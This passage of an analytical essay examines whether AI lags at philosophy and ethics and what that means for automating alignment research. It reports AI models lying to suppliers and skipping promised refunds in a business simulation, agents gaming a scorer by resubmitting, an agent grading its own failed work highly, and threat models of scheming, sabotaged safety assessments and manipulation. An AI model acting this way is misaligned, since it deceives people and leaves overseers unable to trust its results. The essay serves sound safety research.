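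Raters also respond to who they think wrote the advice. Meincke and colleagues ran a second experiment with 642 people. Before seeing any advice, people preferred a human adviser to an AI 72.6% of the time. Another group read human and AI advice with the sources named and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. A third group read the same advice without the sources and preferred the human's 46.3% of the time. Hiding the source deals with this bias, but a persuasive style can still sway raters.

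Another approach is to compare a model's moral judgements with the public's. In Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people had rated 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the real ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 cases. A high correlation can hide such errors, because a model that rated every action two points too high would still correlate perfectly with the public. Even a model that matched the public exactly would only have learned what most people think.

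### Marking arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to get around the lack of agreed answers to conceptual questions. They argue that people can judge whether an objection to utilitarianism is good even if they disagree about utilitarianism. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Expert raters gave each critique an overall score and rated it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness, how central its target was to the text, and how well it succeeded.

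One text claims to derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers think impossible:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.

   *So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.*

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, since if all her beliefs are true, Bertie ought to do whatever she thinks he ought to do. The raters gave that one between 0.95 and 1.

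To compare models, the researchers looked at pairs of critiques of the same text. Whenever a model ranked a pair in the opposite order from Emery Cooper, the main rater, its penalty was the difference between her two marks, so lower scores are better. The table shows the scores of five OpenAI models.

| Model | Version | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
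| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |
| Random marks | | 0.173 |

The differences between neighbouring models may be partly noise, but the loss fell by almost half in 19 months, so AI was clearly getting better at judging philosophical arguments. We can't say whether it improved more slowly than in mathematics, because the two scales can't be compared, and the ranking includes no model from 2026.

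Cooper and colleagues also compared GPT-5, the best model, with human experts, this time by average distance from Cooper's first marks across all the qualities. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his marks were 0.139 away from hers and GPT-5's were 0.208 away. GPT-5 was further from Cooper than two other raters were, by 28% and 40%. The researchers concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance. But the raters were colleagues who probably shared many assumptions, so a philosopher from another tradition might have been further from Cooper than GPT-5 was.

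One grading exercise supports the idea that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. Several experts marked the same 52 critiques separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Almost all the large gaps between their scores shrank to 0.3 or less, including one for a critique whose conclusion they disagreed about. Three gaps stayed large, one of them because the experts disagreed about how compelling an imagined example was.

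The dataset also tests premise 3. Companies mostly use mathematics and code to train models to write out long chains of reasoning. If that skill carried over fully, it should help a model judge philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without this "thinking", and found that it sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and usually made little difference. For example, the loss went from 0.090 to 0.086 with thinking for Claude Opus 4.1, and from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Their best guess is that training on easily verified answers doesn't generalize to these questions.

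This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with its thinking switched off has usually still had the reasoning training. Most of these pairs therefore test only whether longer reasoning helps. A fairer comparison is between two separate models from the French company Mistral, whose medium-sized model had a loss of 0.145 and whose version trained for reasoning had 0.141. That fits premise 3, although the margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest gain. In contrast, OpenAI's loss fell fastest once it began releasing reasoning models, starting with o1, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to show whether the reasoning training was responsible.

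### Marking moral reasoning against criteria

For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI is in charge of something, such as scarce medicine for sick children. The specialists weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to 3 for an essential point. A model then used the criteria to mark the reasoning that other models wrote before answering.

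On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. Their scores barely correlated with their results on benchmarks of mathematics, code and general knowledge (coefficients between −0.25 and 0.22).

This looks like direct evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't transfer to ethics, but the comparison seems to have covered only 14 models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers also had only summaries of the reasoning for most commercial models. In several model families, smaller models beat larger ones, probably because they wrote out more steps and so had more chances to satisfy a criterion.

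Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from the same dilemmas. They asked models to write marking criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, the criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, whereas the models' ordinary answers had covered about 70%. The models evidently knew most of the relevant considerations but left many out of their answers, which is an example of Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition.

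The benchmark's instructions say that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of criteria that seemed too specific, and had another model review the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

They take this as a sign that models reason about ethics better than people had thought. A sceptic could reply that one model rewrote the exam and another marked it. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either the small model knows nearly as much about these dilemmas as the large one, or the exam became too easy to tell them apart. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, mathematicians could show that the old answers were wrong, but nobody can show in the same way that a criterion demands too much, because that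 is a judgement about what good moral reasoning includes.

Tests that ask what a given theory implies are easier to mark. In the second part of *MoReBench*, models must reason according to one of five moral theories. They satisfied 65.9% of the criteria for Kant's theory and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. In October 2026, Zheng, Lee and colleagues introduced a benchmark in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* that tests whether models can understand and apply theories of law. They note that judges working from the same statutes and precedents can reach different decisions because they hold different views of what law is. A marker can check whether a model has applied one of those views correctly, but not which view a judge ought to hold.

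### Business and strategy

Researchers can sometimes test AI's strategic advice by measuring its results instead of asking people whether they like it. In a five-month experiment that began in 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an adviser based on GPT-4 or a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. It improved results by just over 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well, but worsened them by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly. The struggling owners had asked about harder problems. A study based on ratings could easily have missed this harm, because owners can find advice useful when they get it and then lose money by following it.

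A simulation produces results much faster. In Vending-Bench, a test by the start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Its score is the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in early 2026, a record at the time. It also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay and lied to suppliers. So AI is improving at business decisions when a program can add up the profits, but the score doesn't penalize dishonesty.

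Similarly, AI now competes with strong human forecasters on questions whose answers eventually become known. None of these tests measures how well AI advises on a rare decision such as the blockade of Cuba.

### Open-ended research

Research includes both checkable and uncheckable work, so it allows a comparison within one task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running programs. They assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

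This is what we would expect from premise 2. An agent finds out within minutes whether its program runs, but it gets no feedback on whether an experiment answers the question or whether the evidence supports its conclusion. However, there were only two questions, and the judges had their own answers to both, so they may have been harsher on an agent that took a different approach.

### What philosophers report

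Two people with a background in philosophy have given their impressions of how good AI is at it, but neither ran a test. In a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students and professional philosophers. If that is right, models are much worse at philosophy than at mathematics, where they have solved problems that had been open for decades.

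The other is William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought. He has been developing a theory in population ethics called the saturation view, which holds that variety is valuable in itself and that each extra copy of the same kind of life adds less value. In a summary of a February 2026 interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that MacAskill credits ChatGPT Pro with "enormous uplift for formal analytic philosophy". It let him work out mathematical parts of the theory that his training hadn't prepared him for. The help was greatest in the part of philosophy closest to mathematics, as the argument predicts. But MacAskill may have noticed it most there because he needed less help with the rest.

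### Other explanations for a gap

Even if AI does lag in philosophy, a lack of checkable feedback may not be the reason. Companies earn far more from coding tools than they could from philosophy tools. The internet has an enormous amount of code, much of it with a record of every correction. AI companies also employ many programmers, so better coding tools help them build their next model. Few people have tried to make AI good at philosophy. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue that how useful AI becomes to philosophers will depend on how much they help develop it.

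These explanations are hard to separate from checkability, because companies spend money where training works, and training works best with a good checker. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different results.

Models now write Lean proofs of research results, even though there is far less code for the proof assistant Lean than for Python. A shortage of examples therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A checker can evidently make up for it, since a model can practise by checking its own attempts. Philosophy has plenty of text but no checker.

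Profit is harder to rule out as an explanation. Competition mathematics earns almost nothing directly, yet AI has improved at it very quickly, which suggests that checkability matters more. But companies also use mathematics to advertise their models and to teach them to reason. A better test would be well-paid work that is hard to check, such as planning a lawsuit or advising on a merger. If AI improved at this work as fast as at programming, profit would be the better explanation. Researchers would have to score several generations of models on the same cases, using expert judges who didn't know which model had done the work.

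The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were strong at engineering and weak at research judgement. If the needs of AI companies drove progress, AI should be strong at research judgement, because no skill would help these companies more. The finding therefore favours the explanation that AI improves faster where feedback is checkable, though two cases can't settle the matter.

Researchers could also compare models' progress within philosophy. Nobody earns much from formal logic or ethics, so profit can't explain why a model improves faster at one than the other. Researchers could give successive models two sets of arguments, one with hidden errors of logic and the other with hidden errors of judgement, such as a misleading analogy. If checkability matters, the models should get better at finding the errors of logic first. The sets would have to be about equally hard for philosophers,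 or the test would only show that errors of logic are easier to spot.

The most direct test of whether neglect explains the lag would be to train a model specifically for philosophy. A company could train one copy of a model on thousands of marks from philosophers and another on checked answers in a little-studied but checkable subject, spending the same amount on each. It could then test how well both copies find errors that experts had planted in new work. If the philosophy copy improved as much as the other, neglect would explain most of the lag. If its marks rose in training but it found no more planted errors than before, it would have learned to please the philosophers, as premise 4 predicts.

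## Automating alignment research as a test case

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it is easy to grade, such as training a model to lie less often on a standard test. Other parts are very hard to grade, such as deciding whether a model more capable than its developers is safe to release. AI companies want both kinds of work done, so if AI automates the easily graded work faster, neglect is a less likely explanation than it would be for a similar gap between code and philosophy.

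### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Did a measured quantity improve? | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats |
| Normal science | Does the idea fit the data and predict new results? Is the mathematics right? | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
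| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Working out which future failures to guard against |

Carlsmith calls alignment research empirical if people can test it much as they test physics or biology, by experiment and sometimes by proof. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work and a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, which includes philosophy.

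For Carlsmith, whether research counts as conceptual depends on the available tests, not on how deep the idea is. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, because physicists could check its predictions, but he does count the original proposal for debate between models, because the models of 2018 were too weak to test it properly.

Formal proof doesn't always make a question empirical. A proof assistant can confirm a theorem about "agents", but not that the theorem's definition of an agent captures what people are worried about. In a note to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith therefore treats the choice of definition as conceptual. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) considers choosing definitions and deciding which research directions matter to be the field's main bottleneck. In March 2026, he thought AI was unlikely to replace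 human judgement in this work within 18 months.

Carlsmith's plan is to start with the work that people can test:

1. Developers automate empirical alignment research to the level of the best human researchers.
2. They use this labour to run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating AI's work.
3. They use the improved methods to automate conceptual research.

He suggests an experiment in which researchers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities, who can't judge string theory well, would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. If one form of debate let them succeed and another didn't, researchers would learn which to trust. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

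Other experiments would examine the system that produced the work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, see whether it stays reliable on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to predict its reliability on problems they can't check.

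The plan is most vulnerable between its second and third steps, where it depends on a version of the transfer that is doubtful according to premise 3. A method that works on string theory questions with known answers might fail on a question about which future failures to fear. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy, but points out that philosophers often agree about narrower matters, such as whether an objection is forceful.

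He also hopes that developers can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without making major conceptual advances themselves, as they might build an AI physicist without doing much physics. But they would still have to judge whether that AI was safe to use, which he considers partly a conceptual task.

### Experiments with automated researchers

Researchers have started on the plan's first step. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. The weak model, which makes mistakes, stands in for people who may one day supervise AI more capable than themselves. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

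The agents worked on judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Their score was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap between them, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

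Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 devised their own methods, ran the experiments and shared findings, and they recovered 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked a combined 800 hours and could submit unlimited answers for scoring.

The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

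The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified any cheating they detected, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. It also stressed that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation.

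*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

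A program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

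The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The treated models behaved better than the untreated models in almost all of the further tests, in which an AI auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, so the researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison.

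The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it was. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The unseen benchmark and the audits are better evidence, since they show that the improvements weren't only luck.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so on these problems they could choose their own approach, which is part of what people mean by research judgement. But people had chosen the ten failures and approved the benchmarks, and this mattered a great deal. When agents worked against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

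The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The version with "Well-characterized" in its title refers only to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, which fallible people still have to specify.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. An AI correcting a stronger successor is the situation that matters most for the future. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise its score on that same kind of audit, and the trial didn't measure failures outside the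 ten.

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers can't test hundreds of ideas against a fault that takes a week to observe. So even in the empirical half of the field, progress may depend on how quickly people can check results.

### A convincing but false safety assessment

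Someone eventually has to turn many results into a decision about whether to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the company releases the new agents, and they help assess their successors.

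A scheming agent could sabotage alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues set that danger aside. They argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce a convincing but wrong assessment.

Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous model real power and count the harm it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues think that deciding what this evidence shows about a stronger model is a fuzzy task, and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

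At first, people would make most of these judgements and agents would run the tests. But running a test also takes judgement, because an agent looking for misbehaviour has to decide which kinds to look for, how to interpret ambiguous replies and what to report. Later, agents would propose the measurements too, and a flaw in one measurement would affect every study that used it.

Bowkis and colleagues think an agent's mistakes would be harder to find than a human researcher's, partly because training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is being tested.

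The amount of research adds to the problem. If people produce 50 studies a year, 10% have a serious flaw and reviewers catch 80% of those, one flawed study gets through. If agents produce 5,000 studies a year at the same rates, 100 flawed studies get through. If hurried reviewers catch only 60% of the flaws, 200 do.

AI reviewers are an obvious remedy, but they may share the blind spots of the AIs whose work they review. In experiments reported in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), an agent reviewing its own work mostly gave it high marks, even when the work had failed. A reviewer trained by a weak-to-strong method told good work from bad more reliably. But a strong model can become confidently wrong where its weak supervisor has blind spots, according to *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026).

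In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe way to do this, because people may discover that an assessment was false by releasing a dangerous model. A company that misjudges a new training method loses time and money and can try again, but it might not recover from misjudging whether an AI would turn against it.

### Ten studies and one assumption

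An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. Treated as independent evidence, the papers make a strong case. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is false, they could all be misleading.

Suppose the assessment is wrong only if all ten studies mislead. If each has a 20% chance of misleading and the chances are independent, the probability is:

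0.2 × 0.2 × … (ten times) = 0.0000001, or about one in ten million

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that all ten are misleading if it is. The probability of a wrong assessment is then at least one in ten, about a million times higher. Ninety more studies with the same assumption wouldn't reduce that probability.

Even an assessor who only suspects a shared assumption should be much less confident. If there is a 5% chance that the ten studies share it, the probability that they all mislead is about 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200. That is nearly 50,000 times the probability for independent studies, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that they aren't independent.

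Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal that their errors are related. For example, with two coin tosses, one study could mislead if the first coin lands heads, another if the second lands heads, and a third if the coins match. Each would mislead half the time, and knowing that one misled wouldn't help predict whether another did. Yet all three would mislead whenever both coins landed heads, which happens a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if the three were fully independent.

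Human researchers also share assumptions and methods, which causes similar problems, but agents that are copies of one model share its weights and training data as well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check more carefully. Another agent would then predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its accuracy would serve as a score. The score would measure how well the new studies captured the original research, but not whether that research was right.

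### How much of the work can people measure?

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in many areas, including weak-to-strong supervision and the behaviour of released models. In other areas, he argues, they could write a list of criteria, let agents try to satisfy it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

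He also thinks people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could read and understand what it did, because it would be working in their own field. This partly answers the worry about arguments that people can't follow, but only for the early generations of these systems.

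Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight focused on them. If agents lack taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, he suggests letting them try many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. The experiments on automated researchers show that this can work when the results are filtered by a score. When the task is to list future dangers, somebody has to judge which items are good, so producing more of them doesn't help much.

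Repeating an experiment also won't catch a mistake in interpreting it. A commenter on Leike's post argued that researchers make small judgements throughout their work, such as how to organise code, what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate and check them all. Human scientists make such judgements too, but different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one model or a few closely related models did most of the research, the field would lose that protection.

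### Will ordinary science solve the problem first?

Ordinary science needs conceptual work too. A biologist who wants to know how quickly the brain reabsorbs a chemical must first decide what counts as reabsorbing it, and whether two laboratories that report different speeds were measuring the same thing. Companies that want AI to cure diseases will therefore have to make it better at such judgements, and alignment researchers could use the methods they develop.

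Carlsmith makes a similar argument about evaluation. Business strategies, product designs and new approaches to cancer are hard to judge quickly, and whoever automates that work will earn a great deal. AI companies face the same problem in their own research, since a model that flatters its developers could endorse a bad plan for the next system. He finds this reassuring because it gives companies strong reasons to solve the problem.

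The comfort is limited because companies may automate AI research well before biology, so that better ways of evaluating science arrive after AI has become dangerous. Companies may also train AI on measurable tasks until it is generally capable enough to do hard-to-judge work, and Carlsmith thinks this could require more powerful systems that are more likely to scheme. Market pressure also favours methods that are reliable enough for customers. A company can profit from drug research in which one promising candidate in ten fails, but a 10% chance of a false safety assessment would be intolerable.

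Carlsmith is also hopeful because scientists have a good record of judging questions much less clear-cut than whether a number went up. Empirical alignment research has advantages over physics and biology, since researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a model directly and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

This is a good reason to expect AI to become useful in empirical alignment research, but a weaker reason to trust a safety assessment. Science has succeeded partly by making mistakes and recovering from them, and Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He replies that the immediate aim is only to get AI to work as well as the best human researchers. That may be enough to speed up the research, but a company deciding whether to release a model would also need the safety assessment to be correct.

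Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to test how serious the danger is. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI assistance to look for them. If the second team found nearly all of them, there would be less reason to worry about undetected errors. But the test would not cover errors that nobody planted, including any that both the agents writing the papers and the agents checking them mistake for good research.

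## Whether the lag is dangerous, and what has been proposed

A gap between technical and philosophical ability is not always dangerous, as a pocket calculator shows. Premise 5 is that a similar gap in powerful AI would be dangerous, because people need competence in philosophy, ethics and strategy to use such systems safely. Defending this premise requires showing that people will need good answers to hard questions before AI can help find them, and that wrong answers would be hard to correct.

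### Dai's case

Dai argues that technology forces people to make choices they could once put off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. If a company learned to run a million copies of a mind that may be conscious, somebody would have to decide whether deleting a copy is like killing a person, and whether the copies should be allowed to vote.

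Suppose AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, but philosophy only twice as fast. After ten years, people would face a century's worth of new choices with twenty years' worth of new thinking about them.

Dai fears that AI could even slow philosophy down. A system that is better at persuading people than at reasoning may convince them of bad ideas, or assure them that their own bad ideas are good. He has also raised the opposite possibility, that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science because those fields don't have to wait for experiments, but he wasn't sure what would follow.

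Leaders may also fail to see that a problem exists. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may release it with an illegible one. For example, they can understand the problem with a model that deletes users' files, but may miss that a model has a subtly wrong idea of what counts as manipulation.

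Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems can do harm by bringing a system's release forward. Suppose researchers need four years to fix a system's visible faults and three to fix a hidden one, and the company will release the system as soon as the visible faults are fixed. The hidden fault will be fixed a year before release. But if extra staff fix the visible faults in two years, the company will release the system a year before the hidden one is fixed.

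This reasoning assumes that leaders will wait until the visible problems are fixed before releasing a system. One commenter on Dai's post doubted this and expected competition to push companies to release a system even if somebody had shown them a 20% chance of a catastrophic fault. If the commenter is right, fixing visible faults is worth doing, because companies would release the system anyway.

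Partial progress in AI's ability to do philosophy could cause a similar problem. In January 2024 Dai thought that almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy, because it was so bad at it. He worried that people would start to trust it once it seemed better, whether or not it had improved enough. Suppose people get 30 of 100 hard decisions wrong on their own. An AI adviser would get 40 wrong, but people follow it only 5% of the time, so they make about 30.5 mistakes. The adviser then improves and gets 35 wrong, which impresses people enough that they follow it 60% of the time and make 33 mistakes. More trust reduces mistakes only once the adviser gets fewer than 30 wrong. Raters already preferred GPT-4's moral advice to a well-known ethicist's slightly more often than not, so people may already trust AI more than its ability justifies.

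Dai's newest argument is that training an AI to do what people want may make it worse at philosophy:

1. Nobody has settled what values are or what makes them right, so a careful reasoner should be unsure.
2. On some views that a careful reasoner can't rule out, such as the view that there are objective moral facts, it would sometimes be wrong to do what people want.
3. A careful reasoner therefore can't be certain that it should always do what people want.
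4. Training an AI to be firmly committed to people's wishes discourages reasoning that leads to this doubt.

   *So such training may distort the AI's philosophical reasoning, or teach the AI to hide its doubts.*

Dai described this as a recent idea and was unsure how much weight to give it. He assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. One commenter suggested avoiding the conflict by having one system research philosophy without acting on the results, while others act on people's behalf. The fourth step is also open to question, because a system can be unsure about ethics and still have good reasons to defer to people, much as a doctor who is unsure what makes actions right can still refuse to operate without consent. Researchers could test the step by comparing a model before and after such training. If the trained version became worse at finding errors planted in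 arguments for obedience, but not in other arguments, that would be some evidence for Dai's claim.

In June 2026 Forethought asked Dai whether a good future requires philosophers to agree or whether well-designed institutions would be enough, and premise 5 depends heavily on the answer. In online discussions, Dai has argued that collective deliberation won't work by itself, because people disagree about which arguments are better and most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks success would require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepted it. That is a very high standard, and people who disagree about ethics already share courts and parliaments, which let them correct some of their mistakes. But abolishing slavery this way took centuries, and fast technological change may not leave that much time.

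### Carlsmith's limits

Carlsmith agrees that philosophy matters for AI safety but thinks people often exaggerate how much of it they need. He considers an AI revolt the main danger because people might never recover from a successful one, and he thinks it is easy to condemn a revolt without subtle philosophy. An AI that mishandles a philosophical question usually does less damage.

People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. Some of these questions are trivial, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and others are serious, such as whether a fetus is a person. Carlsmith thinks such a mistake threatens the whole future only if it puts people permanently on the wrong path. He adds that when it is hard to say whether a concept covers a case, the answer often matters less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive,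 but the features that make the pattern a doubtful case also make it less like the living things that person cares about.

An AI's idea of honesty doesn't have to be perfect either. An AI that searched through every statement for the most honest one might pick a bizarre one that fits its definition of honesty but not ours. Carlsmith expects less trouble from an AI that works on something else and uses honesty only as a limit on what it does, because its concept only has to hold up under the pressure that system puts on it.

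An AI that isn't trying to seize power can also ask people when it is unsure. People don't need to settle questions about consciousness or the foundations of ethics before building such systems. Carlsmith argues that people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, as they have always had to.

These points weaken premise 5 considerably, because they show that a lag in philosophy can be tolerable as long as mistakes can be corrected and the AI obeys instructions. They are less reassuring if people rely on a system's advice without realising that it involves a philosophical question, since the system may not realise it either.

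### Manipulation

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He would count AI systems manipulating people everywhere as an existential catastrophe, but philosophers have no good account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but an emotional speech is harder to classify. A system that can predict people far better than any teacher or advertiser would constantly raise hard cases unlike any in human experience.

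Asking people may fail for three reasons. The situation may be too complicated for anyone to understand, for example if a million programs deal with one person through an intricate web of data. There may be no time to ask, or the way the AI asks may determine the answer.

Suppose a minister will approve a law only if she hears about the jobs before the costs. She would probably say yes if a well-meaning adviser asked, "Shall I begin with the benefits?" but no if the adviser asked, "Shall I begin with whatever will make you agree?" Both questions describe the same plan accurately, so the adviser can choose her answer by choosing the question. An adviser who asks neither question still has to choose what to begin with.

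People could reduce this problem without solving it. The minister could set rules in advance, such as always hearing the costs first, though a capable adviser could steer her within any simple rule. Researchers could also put both versions of a question to large groups of people. The AI could reasonably rely on the answers if they agreed, but if they disagreed, somebody would have to settle the philosophical question the polling was meant to avoid, which is which version was fairer.

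Carlsmith suspects that honesty raises similar problems. He also worries about decisions that become permanent before anyone notices a mistake, such as early rules for settling space, and about AI systems that reason badly about conflict and negotiation. He hopes people can put off many of these problems until they have safe AI systems to help. They can't put off dealing with manipulation, because the systems that help with the other problems will already be able to manipulate the people they work with.

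### Are models already becoming wise?

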